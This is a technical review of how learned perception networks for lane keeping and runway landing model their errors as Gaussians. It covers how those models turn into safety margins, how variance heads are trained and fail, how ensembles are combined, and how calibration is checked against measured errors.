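# Gaussian error models for learned perception: whether they are justified, and what happens to safety guarantees when they are wrong

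## The Gaussian error assumption and the safety margins built on it

A perception regressor is a neural network trained to estimate a continuous quantity, such as a position, distance or angle, from images or other sensor data. Cars use these networks to find their position in the lane, and aircraft makers are developing them to locate a plane relative to the runway on approach. The estimates always contain some error, so a controller that steers by them, or a monitor that checks whether they are reliable enough to use, needs a description of how large the error may be. The most common description is a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on the estimate. In many recent systems, the network also outputs the width of this distribution for each image. Safety margins are then derived from the distribution by a short calculation, so they will be wrong if the distribution is wrong.

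Lane keeping is a typical use. In *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*, Lee (2026) drives a simulated car at 72 km/h in lanes 4 m wide, with a single front-facing camera. A network processes 40 images a second, and software uses its output to calculate the car's lateral offset, which is its distance from the centre line of the lane. The offset goes into a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a model of the car's motion. For the filter, Lee models the error in the offset as zero-mean random noise, unrelated from one step to the next, with a fixed standard deviation of about 3 mm.

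### The error model

Let x be the image, ŷ(x) the network's estimate, σ(x) its predicted standard deviation and y the true value. The error, or residual, is the true value minus the estimate. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which flips the sign of every bias.) The Gaussian model is then

y = ŷ(x) + e, with e ~ N(0, σ(x)²)

or, as a probability density for the true value once the image is known,

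p(y | x) = 1 / (σ(x)·√(2π)) · exp( −(y − ŷ(x))² / (2σ(x)²) ).

The predicted variance is σ(x)². The model is heteroscedastic when this variance changes with the input. Lee's fixed 3 mm is the simpler case, where the variance is constant.

The true value is treated as random here, while the network's estimate is fixed by the image. Many slightly different positions of the car can produce images that get the same estimate, and the density describes how the true values are spread over all those cases.

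Dividing the error by the predicted standard deviation gives the standardised error,

z = (y − ŷ(x)) / σ(x).

If the Gaussian model is right, z follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, for every image, so errors from easy and hard images can be compared. Suppose the network is 0.15 m off on a clear road where it predicted a standard deviation of 0.05 m. Then z = 3, and an error at least that large, in either direction, should occur about once in 370 images. The same 0.15 m error on a wet night, with a predicted standard deviation of 0.15 m, gives z = 1, which is not unusual.

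Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, apply the same scaling to the corners of a runway. They model the true pixel position of each corner as Gaussian around the network's predicted position, with the network's predicted covariance (the variances of several outputs and their correlations). They class any departure from this model as a fault and handle faults separately. They therefore assume Gaussian errors only in normal operation, which is a weaker claim than that perception errors are Gaussian in general.

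The Gaussian is popular partly because the sum of many small independent disturbances tends towards it, but probably more because it is convenient. It stays Gaussian under addition and linear transformation, and most filters and controllers are designed to take a Gaussian as input. For this reason, *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) offers a Gaussian version of its network's uncertainty, although a heavier-tailed distribution described the measured errors better.

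### From the error model to a margin

A chance constraint is a requirement that a safety condition hold with at least a stated probability. For a car whose true lateral offset y must not exceed a limit b, with a permitted violation probability δ, it reads

Pr(y ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ.

The controller does not know y, only the estimate ŷ and the predicted σ. Subtracting the estimate from both sides of y ≤ b and dividing by σ turns the condition into z ≤ (b − ŷ)/σ. Under the Gaussian model z is standard normal, so the probability of this event is Φ((b − ŷ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Requiring that value to be at least 1 − δ, and inverting Φ, gives

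ŷ ≤ b − Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)·σ.

The controller can now satisfy an ordinary limit on the estimate, tightened by a safety margin of Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)·σ. The network supplies σ, while the standard normal quantile, Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), comes entirely from the assumption that the errors are Gaussian.

Take a vehicle that estimates its lateral offset by camera with a predicted standard deviation of 0.10 m, and a designer who permits a violation probability of 1 in 1,000. The quantile is 3.09, so the margin is 3.09 × 0.10 = 0.31 m. In a lane 4 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide touches the marking at an offset of 1.10 m, and the controller must therefore keep the estimated offset at or below 0.79 m. Other choices of δ give other margins:

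| Permitted violation probability | Standard normal quantile | Margin at σ = 0.10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.645 | 0.16 m |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.23 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.31 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 0.43 m |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.52 m |

Under a Gaussian error model, reducing the probability that an error exceeds the safety margin from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 million takes only 36 cm of extra margin. The increase is this small because the tail of a Gaussian thins out extremely fast, so the safety claim is only as good as the evidence that real errors thin out as fast.

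The formula is widely used in vehicle control. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026) describes a steering controller that tightens its handling limits by 1.645 standard deviations, the 95% level, and accepts a small, penalised violation when no steering command can satisfy the tightened limits. *On Disturbance-Aware Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning* (Masoni, Palermo and colleagues, 2025) plans racing lines with a margin at the track edges that is also a quantile multiplied by the standard deviation, although the uncertainty comes from disturbances to the vehicle, not from cameras.

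Some designers require a larger margin than the plain quantile gives. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) sets δ at 0.001 and requires safety for the average over the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. For the camera-guided vehicle, this raises the factor from 3.09 to 3.37 and the margin from 0.31 m to 0.34 m. This condition is stronger than the chance constraint, since it implies the chance constraint but is not implied by it. The paper incorrectly presents the two as equivalent.

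The error model and the safety margins built on it matter more when a vehicle has less room. Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025), in *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*, point out that on a well-marked highway the estimation error is small relative to the road width, so a controller can treat the estimate as exact. On a narrow road, the error can be as large as the deviation the lane permits.

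The probability in a chance constraint also applies to a single moment. If errors were independent from image to image, a camera running at Lee's 40 images a second would produce an error beyond the 1-in-1,000 margin about once every 25 seconds. A designer who wants a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an error per trip needs a different δ and must know how errors in successive images depend on one another.

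### Separate claims inside one assumption

The Gaussian model used in the derivation combines five assumptions: errors average zero for every input, the predicted variance is correct for every input, the error distribution has a Gaussian shape, errors are independent over time and across outputs, and all of this is as true in operation as it was in testing. Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

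Assuming that the error has zero mean for every input is much stronger than assuming that it has zero mean overall. A lane network could err to the left in left-hand bends and to the right in right-hand bends, and its average error over a test set would still be zero, but the margin would be off centre in any one bend. If the vehicle with the 0.31 m margin is on average 5 cm closer to the marking than its camera indicates, the margin shrinks to 0.26 m and the violation probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. Walia and colleagues simulate a harsher case, a sensor that reads 10% too high with random scatter about a hundredth of that size. In a one-dimensional test, a standard filter without any term for this bias had a typical tracking error of 0.25, against 0.013 for a filter that included it. The bias in that test was in the safe direction, and the vehicle stopped well short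 of its limit. In a second, two-dimensional test, about 14% of the runs with the standard filter failed.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, go further and treat the error as an unknown but fixed function of the system's state, so a car in the same state makes the same error every time. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) applies this view to deep networks that meet unfamiliar inputs. If this view is correct, the zero-mean assumption is false in almost every state, and a Gaussian can at best describe how errors vary across states. Dean and colleagues therefore require a bound on the size of the error instead of a probability. Walia and colleagues object that a single worst-case bound for all states makes the controller needlessly cautious in many of them.

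A predicted variance can be right on average but wrong for nearly every image, too large on easy ones and too small on hard ones. Lee's experiments have a similar mismatch. The filter uses a constant standard deviation of 3 mm, but the noise Lee adds to the measured offset is proportional to the offset, so it is zero on the centre line and grows towards the edge of the lane. At a noise level of 1.5% and an offset of 1 m, the noise has a standard deviation of nearly 9 mm, almost three times the filter's value, and the car is also closer to the lane marking.

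Two error distributions can have the same mean and variance but differ greatly in how often they produce large errors. Klushyn and colleagues give several reasons to expect heavy tails from networks that locate points in images: hidden or cut-off objects, ambiguous scenes, mistakes by human annotators, and a training loss that levels off, so it barely increases when an already large error grows. Simulated errors can instead have lighter tails than a Gaussian. Lee draws the added noise from a uniform distribution, which cannot produce an error larger than 1.73 standard deviations. This was adequate for Lee's purpose of estimating the vision system's uncertainty, but a car that completes a lap under such noise has not faced any error of the size that a 3.09-sigma margin is meant to absorb.

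Independence over time lets a filter treat each image as new evidence. The average of 40 independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, has a standard deviation of only 0.016 m. But a worn lane marking that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next, and averaging then reduces the error very little. Independence across outputs matters when a system combines several estimates. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict each runway corner with separate standard deviations for the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and no correlation between them. Their monitor raises an alarm when the corners do not fit the known shape of the runway. They acknowledge that the monitor becomes less effective as the errors of different corners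 become more correlated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can still fit that shape, and the monitor will not detect the errors.

All the other claims depend on the last one, that errors behave in operation as they did in testing. Valentin and colleagues expect the predicted uncertainty to be correct only on data to which the network generalises, and warn that on other data the network may be highly confident and severely wrong. Klushyn and colleagues describe their learned spread as specific to the conditions the training data cover, and readjust it on held-out images chosen to represent the intended use. Trisovic and colleagues do not make the assumption. They think no distribution reliably describes a vision system's road-curvature errors, so they have the controller satisfy its constraints for a set of plausible road shapes, which means giving up a formal guarantee.

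### Noise in the data and ignorance in the network

An estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Glare, an occluded marking or careless labelling leaves the right answer ambiguous, and more training examples of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, because the training data covered some conditions thinly or not at all. A network that was never trained on snow may predict the same 0.10 m uncertainty on a snow-covered road as on a dry one, because nothing in its training led it to predict a larger value.

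A common way to measure ignorance is to train several networks and compare them. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the mean of their predicted variances measures the noise, and the variance of their estimates measures the ignorance. Suppose every network predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.10 m on the snowy road, while their offset estimates have a standard deviation of 0.30 m. The total variance is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 m², so the combined standard deviation is 0.32 m, and the 1-in-1,000 margin grows from 0.31 m to 0.98 m. This method separates noise from ignorance imperfectly. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such methods, points out that a systematic error in the estimate inflates the learned noise variance, while the usual measures of ignorance omit it.

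### Typical errors and rare errors

Accuracy scores mainly reflect typical errors, so they can hide the rare ones that matter for a safety guarantee. The best networks of Valentin and colleagues locate runway corners with a mean error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, but they also show an image in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. For the camera-guided vehicle, Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 m have a mean absolute size of 8.0 cm. If one error in every 1,000 is replaced by an error of one metre, which is enough to put the car across the marking, the mean rises only to 8.1 cm. That change is too small to notice when comparing accuracy scores, but the one-metre errors alone would use up the entire permitted risk of 1 in 1,000.

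## How a network is trained to predict its own error variance

A perception dataset gives the true position for each image, but not how far a network's estimate is likely to be from it. A network therefore has no labels from which to learn σ(x) directly. The usual solution, which Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994, is a loss that scores the estimate and the predicted variance together. It is called the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, because it is minus the logarithm of the density that the Gaussian model gives to the true value:

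L = ½·log σ(x)² + (y − ŷ(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + constant.

The first term grows with the predicted variance, while the second, which penalizes the error, shrinks. For an error of 0.30 m, leaving out the constant, the loss is 2.2 at a predicted standard deviation of 0.10 m, −0.7 at 0.30 m and 0.05 at 1 m. The average loss is lowest when the network predicts a standard deviation about as large as its typical error on similar images. In practice, the network has one output for the estimate and another, a, for the variance, and a function such as log(1 + eᵃ) keeps the variance positive.

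### What the loss recovers

Take a single input x, and let μ and s² be the true mean and variance of y for that input. If the network outputs an estimate ŷ and a variance v, its average loss is

½·log v + (s² + (ŷ − μ)²) / (2v),

because the average squared distance of y from any fixed number is the variance plus the squared distance of that number from the mean. Whatever v is, the loss is smallest at ŷ = μ. Its derivative with respect to v is then (v − s²)/(2v²), which is negative below s² and positive above it, so the minimum lies at v = s². With unlimited data, a network flexible enough to choose both outputs freely for every input would recover the true conditional mean and variance.

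This derivation requires the errors to have a finite variance, but it doesn't depend on the shape of their distribution. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) repeats the common view that the loss assumes normally distributed errors, and justifies the assumption by citing the many independent sources of error. A designer needs that assumption only to treat the two outputs as specifying a complete distribution, as the margin formula does.

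Minimizing the loss does not make errors Gaussian either, and the loss value cannot reveal whether they are. Its minimum average is ½·log s² + ½, which depends on the error variance s² but not on the shape of the distribution. Suppose that 99% of a vehicle's errors have a standard deviation of 0.087 m and the other 1% have one of 0.50 m, with no visible difference between the images that produce the two groups. The overall standard deviation is 0.10 m, so the network learns the same σ and reaches the same loss as it would with Gaussian errors. But errors exceed the 0.31 m margin about once in 350 images instead of once in 1,000.

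Real data can show the same pattern. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trains a network to estimate forest biomass between satellite laser measurements. Its standardised errors had a standard deviation of 0.997, very close to the correct value of 1, but 79% of the errors were smaller than one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a Gaussian. If the variance is right and too many errors are small, some of the others must be larger to compensate.

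### Hard images lose their influence on training

Training approaches the minimum in small steps along the gradient of the loss. For one image, the gradients are

∂L/∂ŷ = (ŷ − y)/σ² and ∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − ŷ)²)/(2σ⁴).

Dividing the gradient on the estimate by σ² gives images with a large predicted variance too little influence on training. Suppose an easy image has an error of 0.05 m and a predicted standard deviation of 0.05 m, and for a hard image both are 0.50 m. The gradients are 20 and 2, so the hard image has ten times the error but a tenth of the influence. With squared error alone, it would have ten times the influence.

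In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. Training on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian loss, part of the wave was still badly fitted after ten million. The network trained with the Gaussian loss first learned something close to a straight line, with a variance to match its errors. Once it began to fit one part of the wave, the predicted variance fell there and the gradients from that part grew, so the rest of the wave had less influence on training. By the end, training behaved as if points from the badly fitted region were drawn about a hundred times less often than under uniform sampling.

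In a second task, the network had to predict how a sliding object would move. Its typical error was 0.0192 when trained with the Gaussian loss and 0.0068 with squared error. With the Gaussian loss, the network had large errors and predicted large variances on examples in which objects interacted. These variances correctly reflected the network's errors, but the errors did not have to be so large. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) describes the same effect in datasets where some target values are rare, and calls it "optimization laziness".

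*Halo* (2026), a paper on forecasting, reports that learning a variance also improves the point estimate, because noisy examples then get less weight and disturb training less. Whether this weighting helps depends on why the errors are large. If glare has erased the lane marking, the network can learn little from the image, but if the marking is only faint, more training might reduce the error. The predicted variance is large in both cases, so both images get less weight.

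Seitzer and colleagues' remedy is the β-weighted loss, which multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient on the estimate becomes (ŷ − y)/σ^(2−2β). At β = 0 this is the original loss, and at β = 1 the estimate gets the same gradient as under squared error. At β = 0.5, which they recommend, the easy and hard images above have equal influence. This setting cut the error in the sliding task to 0.0064. On 12 standard regression datasets, it statistically tied with the most accurate method on seven, compared with five for the original loss and all 12 for squared error. On their one perception task, estimating depth from indoor photographs, the error fell only from 0.385 to 0.379, and the log-likelihood, which scores the estimate and variance together, got worse.

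In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) object that Seitzer and colleagues never checked whether the predicted variances were calibrated. They also point out that even at β = 1, the variance affects the estimate through the layers the two outputs share. Their method multiplies the gradient on the estimate by σ², which cancels the division by σ², and stops the variance's gradient from reaching the shared layers. Every update to the estimate is then the same as under squared error, so they can prove that learning a variance does not reduce accuracy.

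*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) retested these methods with modern networks and found hardly any of the reported loss of accuracy. The 13 targets were ten properties of molecules, two tabular datasets, and people's ages estimated from photographs. On the photographs, every method had a mean error of about 4.9 years. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best, which is before the estimate has finished improving. Early stopping cannot explain the poor fit to the sine wave, because that network was trained for ten million updates. But Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks tended to fit the wave better, so the problem may be milder in the large networks that perception systems use.

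The method of Stirn and colleagues did poorly in this comparison. On the photographs, its likelihood was worse than that of a model with one constant variance. On the molecules, its errors were often larger where it predicted a smaller variance. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that layers trained only to produce the estimate may discard information needed to predict the variance. A lane network, for example, could learn to ignore spray on the lens because spray does not change the car's position, even though it makes large errors more likely.

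### Training errors are too small

The derivation assumed unlimited data, but real training sets are finite, and a flexible network can reproduce some of its training labels exactly. For such an image the squared error is zero and the loss is just ½·log σ², which falls without limit as σ approaches zero. Stirn and Knowles (2021) point out in *Variational Variance* that the gradient on the estimate also contains 1/σ², so a shrinking variance acts like a rising learning rate, and tiny errors cause large updates just when training should be settling down. Their remedy was a prior distribution that penalises extreme variances.

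Another remedy is to penalise complexity in the network. In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) trained many models with separate penalties on the parts that predict the estimate and the variance. When the penalties were weak, the estimate passed through nearly every training point and the predicted variance vanished. When most of the penalty fell on the estimate, it went flat and the predicted variance followed each individual error. Good models lay in a narrow region between these extremes, with a sharp boundary in places. Their analysis reduces the search for the two penalty strengths to a search over one number. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) extends this work. It proves, for idealised, fully flexible models, that the loss without penalties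 has no finite minimum and that penalising only one of the two parts does not fix this. Jordahn and colleagues doubt that this approach is right for large networks, because the tuning takes a lot of computation and such networks often keep improving on new data after they fit every training point.

A network's predicted variance can be too small long before it collapses. Suppose the network's estimate for some kind of scene is in effect the average of the labels of five similar training images, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.10 m. Each label pulls the average towards itself, so the training errors have a standard deviation of only 0.089 m, while errors on new images of the same kind have a standard deviation of 0.110 m. If the network learns its variance from the training errors, a margin meant to fail once in 1,000 images will fail about once in 170.

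Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, proves that the expected squared error on a new label exceeds that on the training label by twice the covariance between the training label and the estimate. This covariance tends to grow as the network fits its training data more closely. In one of Regier's runs, the estimate kept improving for 337 passes through the data, while the predicted variance matched the real errors steadily less well. Stopping early can only compromise between a good estimate and a good variance. The β-weighted loss and the separated gradients made little difference in Regier's tests, because with either one the network still learns the variance from its errors on the training examples.

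Regier's remedy, cross-fitting, divides the data into, say, ten parts and trains ten networks, each leaving out a different part. It records each network's errors on the part it was not trained on, and another network then learns the error distribution from those errors. In one test, networks reconstructed distant galaxies from simulated telescope images distorted by gravity. The squared errors were on average 1.20 times the predicted variances under standard training and 1.03 times under cross-fitting. Training time rose from less than ten minutes to about an hour.

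Two conditions limit how far this carries over to perception. Regier's networks estimated up to 256 quantities at once from 10,000 examples, but cross-fitting had a negligible advantage in a version of one problem with only two quantities. A lane network that outputs a single offset and trains on millions of images may therefore gain little from it. Regier's proof also assumes independent examples. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a designer who leaves out random frames will still get errors that are too small, and should leave out whole drives instead.

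### Variance heads on a frozen network

A less demanding way to avoid relying on training errors is to finish training the estimate first, freeze the network, and fit only a variance output, or head, on data the network has not seen. Freezing leaves the estimate unchanged, so it cannot get worse. Klushyn and colleagues use such heads for their runway keypoints partly because changing the predictions of a network already in service may require new evaluation or certification.

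If a frozen estimate is biased for some input, the average loss above is smallest at v = s² + (ŷ − μ)², the variance plus the squared bias. For the vehicle with the 5 cm bias towards the marking, a well-trained head would predict a standard deviation of 0.112 m instead of 0.10 m, and the margin would grow from 0.31 m to 0.35 m. This would reduce the violation probability from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 640. That is still above the 1 in 1,000 target, because the wider Gaussian is still centred on the biased estimate.

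Jordahn and colleagues' comparison is good evidence for using held-out data. Before any correction, the networks that learned the estimate and variance together predicted variances close to zero on the molecules and photographs. On the photographs, the original Gaussian loss gave an average negative log-likelihood of 27.4, where lower is better. Multiplying all the predicted variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data, reduced this to 3.37. A head on a frozen network reached 3.25, and for one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough for such a head to beat all the rescaled networks. Klushyn and colleagues fit their heads to errors on the training images and rescale afterwards. Rescaling corrects the overall size of the variances, but not errors in how they differ from image to image.

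The head also needs the right input. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) found that a head given only the network's estimate misses noise that depends on the image, so it gives the head the original input as well. Jordahn and colleagues instead connect simple linear heads to the network's intermediate layers. Heads on the last layer alone usually did worse. For most targets, a more complex head could still extract the missing information from that layer, but it could not for the photographs, which suggests that the layer no longer contained that information.

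Their best version averages the Gaussians from several heads, all centred on the same estimate but with different widths. Such an average has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. Across the 13 targets, the rescaled networks trained with the original loss had 90% intervals that contained 93.7% of the true values, but 99% intervals that contained only 98.0%. The intervals were too wide for ordinary errors and too narrow for large ones, with twice as many values outside the 99% interval as there should be. For the averaged heads, the 99% intervals contained 98.8%. The Gaussian intervals may have failed because the errors are heavy-tailed or because the variances were wrong for individual inputs, and either would make a margin computed from σ too small.

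Frozen heads are not reliably better than joint training at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Jordahn and colleagues used predicted variance to identify molecules from an unfamiliar dataset, frozen heads did better than the original loss for five of the ten properties and worse for the other five.

### Ensembles and what a single Gaussian loses

A group of networks trained to measure ignorance by their disagreement is called an ensemble. Its M members start from different random weights, and each has its own estimate μₘ and variance σₘ². As *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) defines it, the ensemble's prediction is the equal mixture of their Gaussians,

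p(y | x) = (1/M) · Σ N(y; μₘ, σₘ²).

This mixture's negative log-likelihood is never higher than the average of its members'. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on El Niño forecasts, derives this bound from the convexity of the loss. The bound does not ensure that the mixture is calibrated.

The calibration of ensembles varies widely. In the biomass study, an ensemble that used only the disagreement between its members had standardised errors with a standard deviation of 10.3, so its uncertainties were about ten times too small. When each member also predicted a variance, the standard deviation fell to 1.76, so the ensemble was still overconfident. Regier found predicted variances up to about five times too large, because averaging had made the estimate more accurate while each member still predicted a variance that matched its own larger errors. An ensemble therefore needs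 checking against real errors, just as a single network does. It also needs more computation, since running five members on 40 camera images a second takes 200 network runs a second.

Designers usually replace the mixture with a single Gaussian before passing the prediction to a filter or controller. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) gives the standard method, which keeps only the mixture's mean and variance. The variance is the same sum of noise and disagreement as in the snowy road example.

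Suppose a road has a worn lane marking next to a seam of tar that looks like a lane marking. One network detects the marking and places the car 0.40 m left of the centre line. Another detects the seam and places the car 0.40 m to the right. Both predict a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The collapsed Gaussian has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 m², so its standard deviation is 0.41 m.

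| | Mixture of the two | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely offset | 0.40 m left or right | 0 |
| Probability that the car is within 0.20 m of the centre line | 2% | 37% |
| Offset exceeded to the right with probability 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 m | 1.27 m |

A controller that receives the single Gaussian treats the car as centred and does not steer, although both networks place it well off centre. It also requires a margin almost twice as large as the mixture does. This margin exceeds the 1.10 m of free space on either side of the car, so no steering command could satisfy it.

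Collapsing the mixture into a single Gaussian can also make the margin too small. Suppose nine members of a ten-member ensemble place the car on the centre line and one places it 1 m to the right, all with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The single Gaussian has a mean of 0.10 m and a standard deviation of 0.32 m, so its 1-in-1,000 limit is 1.08 m. Under the mixture, the probability of exceeding that limit is 2.2%, or 22 times the permitted risk. The outlying network may well be wrong, but the single Gaussian no longer shows that one network placed the car 1 m to the right.

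Common accuracy and coverage scores can miss the difference between single-peaked and multi-peaked predictions. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) trained a network with a single Gaussian output on a problem whose true answer often has two separate peaks. The predicted Gaussian fell between the peaks, with an inflated variance. The network's 90% prediction sets still contained the truth at the right rate, but they covered more than half of the possible range. *Inverse modelling of a laser-plasma accelerator* (2026) compared an ensemble limited to a single peak with one whose members could each predict several. The two had nearly the same accuracy, and both had 95% intervals that contained 95% of the true values. Only the negative log-likelihood differed clearly, at −0.81 for the single-peak ensemble and −1.91 for the other.

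## Checking predicted variances and error shape against measured errors

None of these training methods guarantees that the predicted variances will match the network's errors on new images, or that those errors will be Gaussian, so a designer has to check both against measured errors. The designer records errors on drives or flights not used in training, estimates how much of each error comes from the reference measurement, counts the cases that leave no error to measure, divides the remaining errors by their predicted standard deviations, and tests the results. A mistake in an early step can make a later test pass or fail for the wrong reason.

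### Collecting the errors

As with cross-fitting, the designer should divide the recordings by run (a whole drive or landing approach), never by frame. The designer should train the network on one group of runs, adjust its variances on a second, and do the final test on a third that has not been used for either purpose.

The true position in each image is also a measurement, usually from satellite positioning, a survey or a human annotator. If its error is independent of the network's, the variance of the measured error is the sum of the two variances. A reference with a standard deviation of 0.03 m barely matters for a network whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 m, since the measured standard deviation is 0.104 m. But if the network's standard deviation is also 0.03 m, the measured one is 0.042 m, which is 41% too large. The designer can allow for this by dividing each error by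 √(σ² + r²) instead of σ, where r is the standard deviation of the reference.

Systematic reference errors are harder to handle. At 72 km/h, a 10-millisecond offset between the camera and reference clocks shifts the car's apparent position along the road by 0.20 m. If the training labels came from the same reference, the network learns this bias, and the measured errors average zero even though the estimates are wrong. Detecting the bias requires a second, independent reference.

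### Detections that leave no error

A lane network returns an offset for every image, but a network that detects runways or other vehicles may find nothing, find the same object twice, or mark a tree as a vehicle. The designer therefore has to match predictions to real objects before measuring their errors. Klushyn and colleagues check the calibration of their keypoints only on matched objects, because a missed object has no meaningful location error.

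Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, match detections to true objects by overlap, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. They class a detection with an overlap of at least 0.5 as a true positive, or as a duplicate if a more confident detection already covers the same object. Detections with an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 are localisation errors, and those below 0.1 are false positives. Separating these groups keeps a few detections with very large errors from dominating the statistics of the accurate ones.

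However, matching also removes the errors that matter most for a safety margin. Suppose a predicted box has the right size but lies a distance d to one side of an object of width w. The overlap is (w − d)/(w + d), which drops below 0.5 once d exceeds w/3. For a vehicle 60 pixels wide, a detection with a sideways error above 20 pixels cannot count as a true positive. If the predicted standard deviation is 5 pixels, the measured errors will stop at four standard deviations, even if the network sometimes makes larger ones.

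A confidence threshold does not cause this problem if the system applies the same threshold in service. The designer should collect the errors after applying it. But matching requires the true position, which the system does not have in service, so the controller will also receive the mismatched detections. The designer should therefore report the rates of missed and mismatched detections next to the error statistics and count them against the same permitted risk. If one detection in 1,000 is a dangerous mismatch, these mismatches alone use up a permitted risk of 1 in 1,000.

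### Why raw errors are the wrong thing to test

It is tempting to test the measured errors for normality straight away. But the heteroscedastic model predicts a Gaussian for each image, with a different width each time, and a mixture of Gaussians of different widths is not Gaussian. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of images and 3 on the other 10%. Their overall variance is

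0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 3² = 1.8.

The average fourth power of a zero-mean Gaussian error is three times the fourth power of its standard deviation, so for the pooled errors it is

3 × (0.9 × 1⁴ + 0.1 × 3⁴) = 27.

The kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, is the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance, which here is 27/1.8² = 8.3. For a Gaussian it is 3. A normality test on the raw errors would therefore reject a model that is exactly right for every image.

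The designer should first compute the standardised error z for each image. If the network predicted standard deviations of 1 and 3 on the right images, the standardised errors are standard normal, with a kurtosis of 3. If it predicted the overall value of 1.34 for every image, the kurtosis stays at 8.3. Excess kurtosis after standardising can therefore come from heavy-tailed errors on each image or from wrong variances for individual images.

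### Coverage curves and quantile-quantile plots

For a probability p, the Gaussian model gives a central interval that should contain a share p of the true values. The observed coverage is the share that it does contain:

C(p) = (number of errors with |z| ≤ Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)) / n.

*Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) describes a calibration curve, which plots C(p) against p for many values of p and lies on the diagonal if the coverage is right. Klushyn and colleagues reduce the curve to one number by averaging the gap between C(p) and p over the levels from 1% to 99%. This average leaves out the levels above 99%, which matter for small risks. A shortfall of one percentage point is trivial at the 50% level, but at the 99.9% level it raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000.

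Coverage also stops being informative once it reaches 100%. If every error falls inside a 90% interval, the interval is too wide, but coverage doesn't show by how much, as *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) points out. A central interval also treats errors to the left and right alike, so coverage can be too low because the predictions are biased or because the variances are too small. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* when they simulated long-tailed noise in the positions of runway corners. One of their methods for computing the aircraft's position assumes Gaussian noise. Its coverage was wrong, but they could not tell from the curve whether its estimates were biased or its variances too small.

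A one-sided version resolves the ambiguity. *Model-Free Local Recalibration of Neural Networks* (Torres, Nott and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability that the predicted distribution assigns to values below the true one, which is Φ(z) for the Gaussian model. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the predictions are biased, they cluster near one end, and if the predicted variances are too small, they cluster near both.

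When a network predicts several quantities, the designer has to check their errors jointly as well as individually. Valentin and colleagues rotate each error into directions in which the predicted errors are uncorrelated. They then require the error to fall inside an interval of probability p^(1/d) in each of the d directions, so that all d conditions hold with probability p. In their trial on a real landing approach, a filter's position estimates had roughly the right coverage in each of the three coordinates, but not jointly.

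A quantile-quantile plot shows the shape of the distribution more directly. The designer sorts the standardised errors from smallest to largest and plots the i-th of n against the standard normal quantile Φ⁻¹((i − ½)/n). Points from a correct model lie near the diagonal. A bias shifts the line up or down, and predicted variances that are too small make it steeper than the diagonal. Heavy tails bend the points below the diagonal at the left end and above it at the right end.

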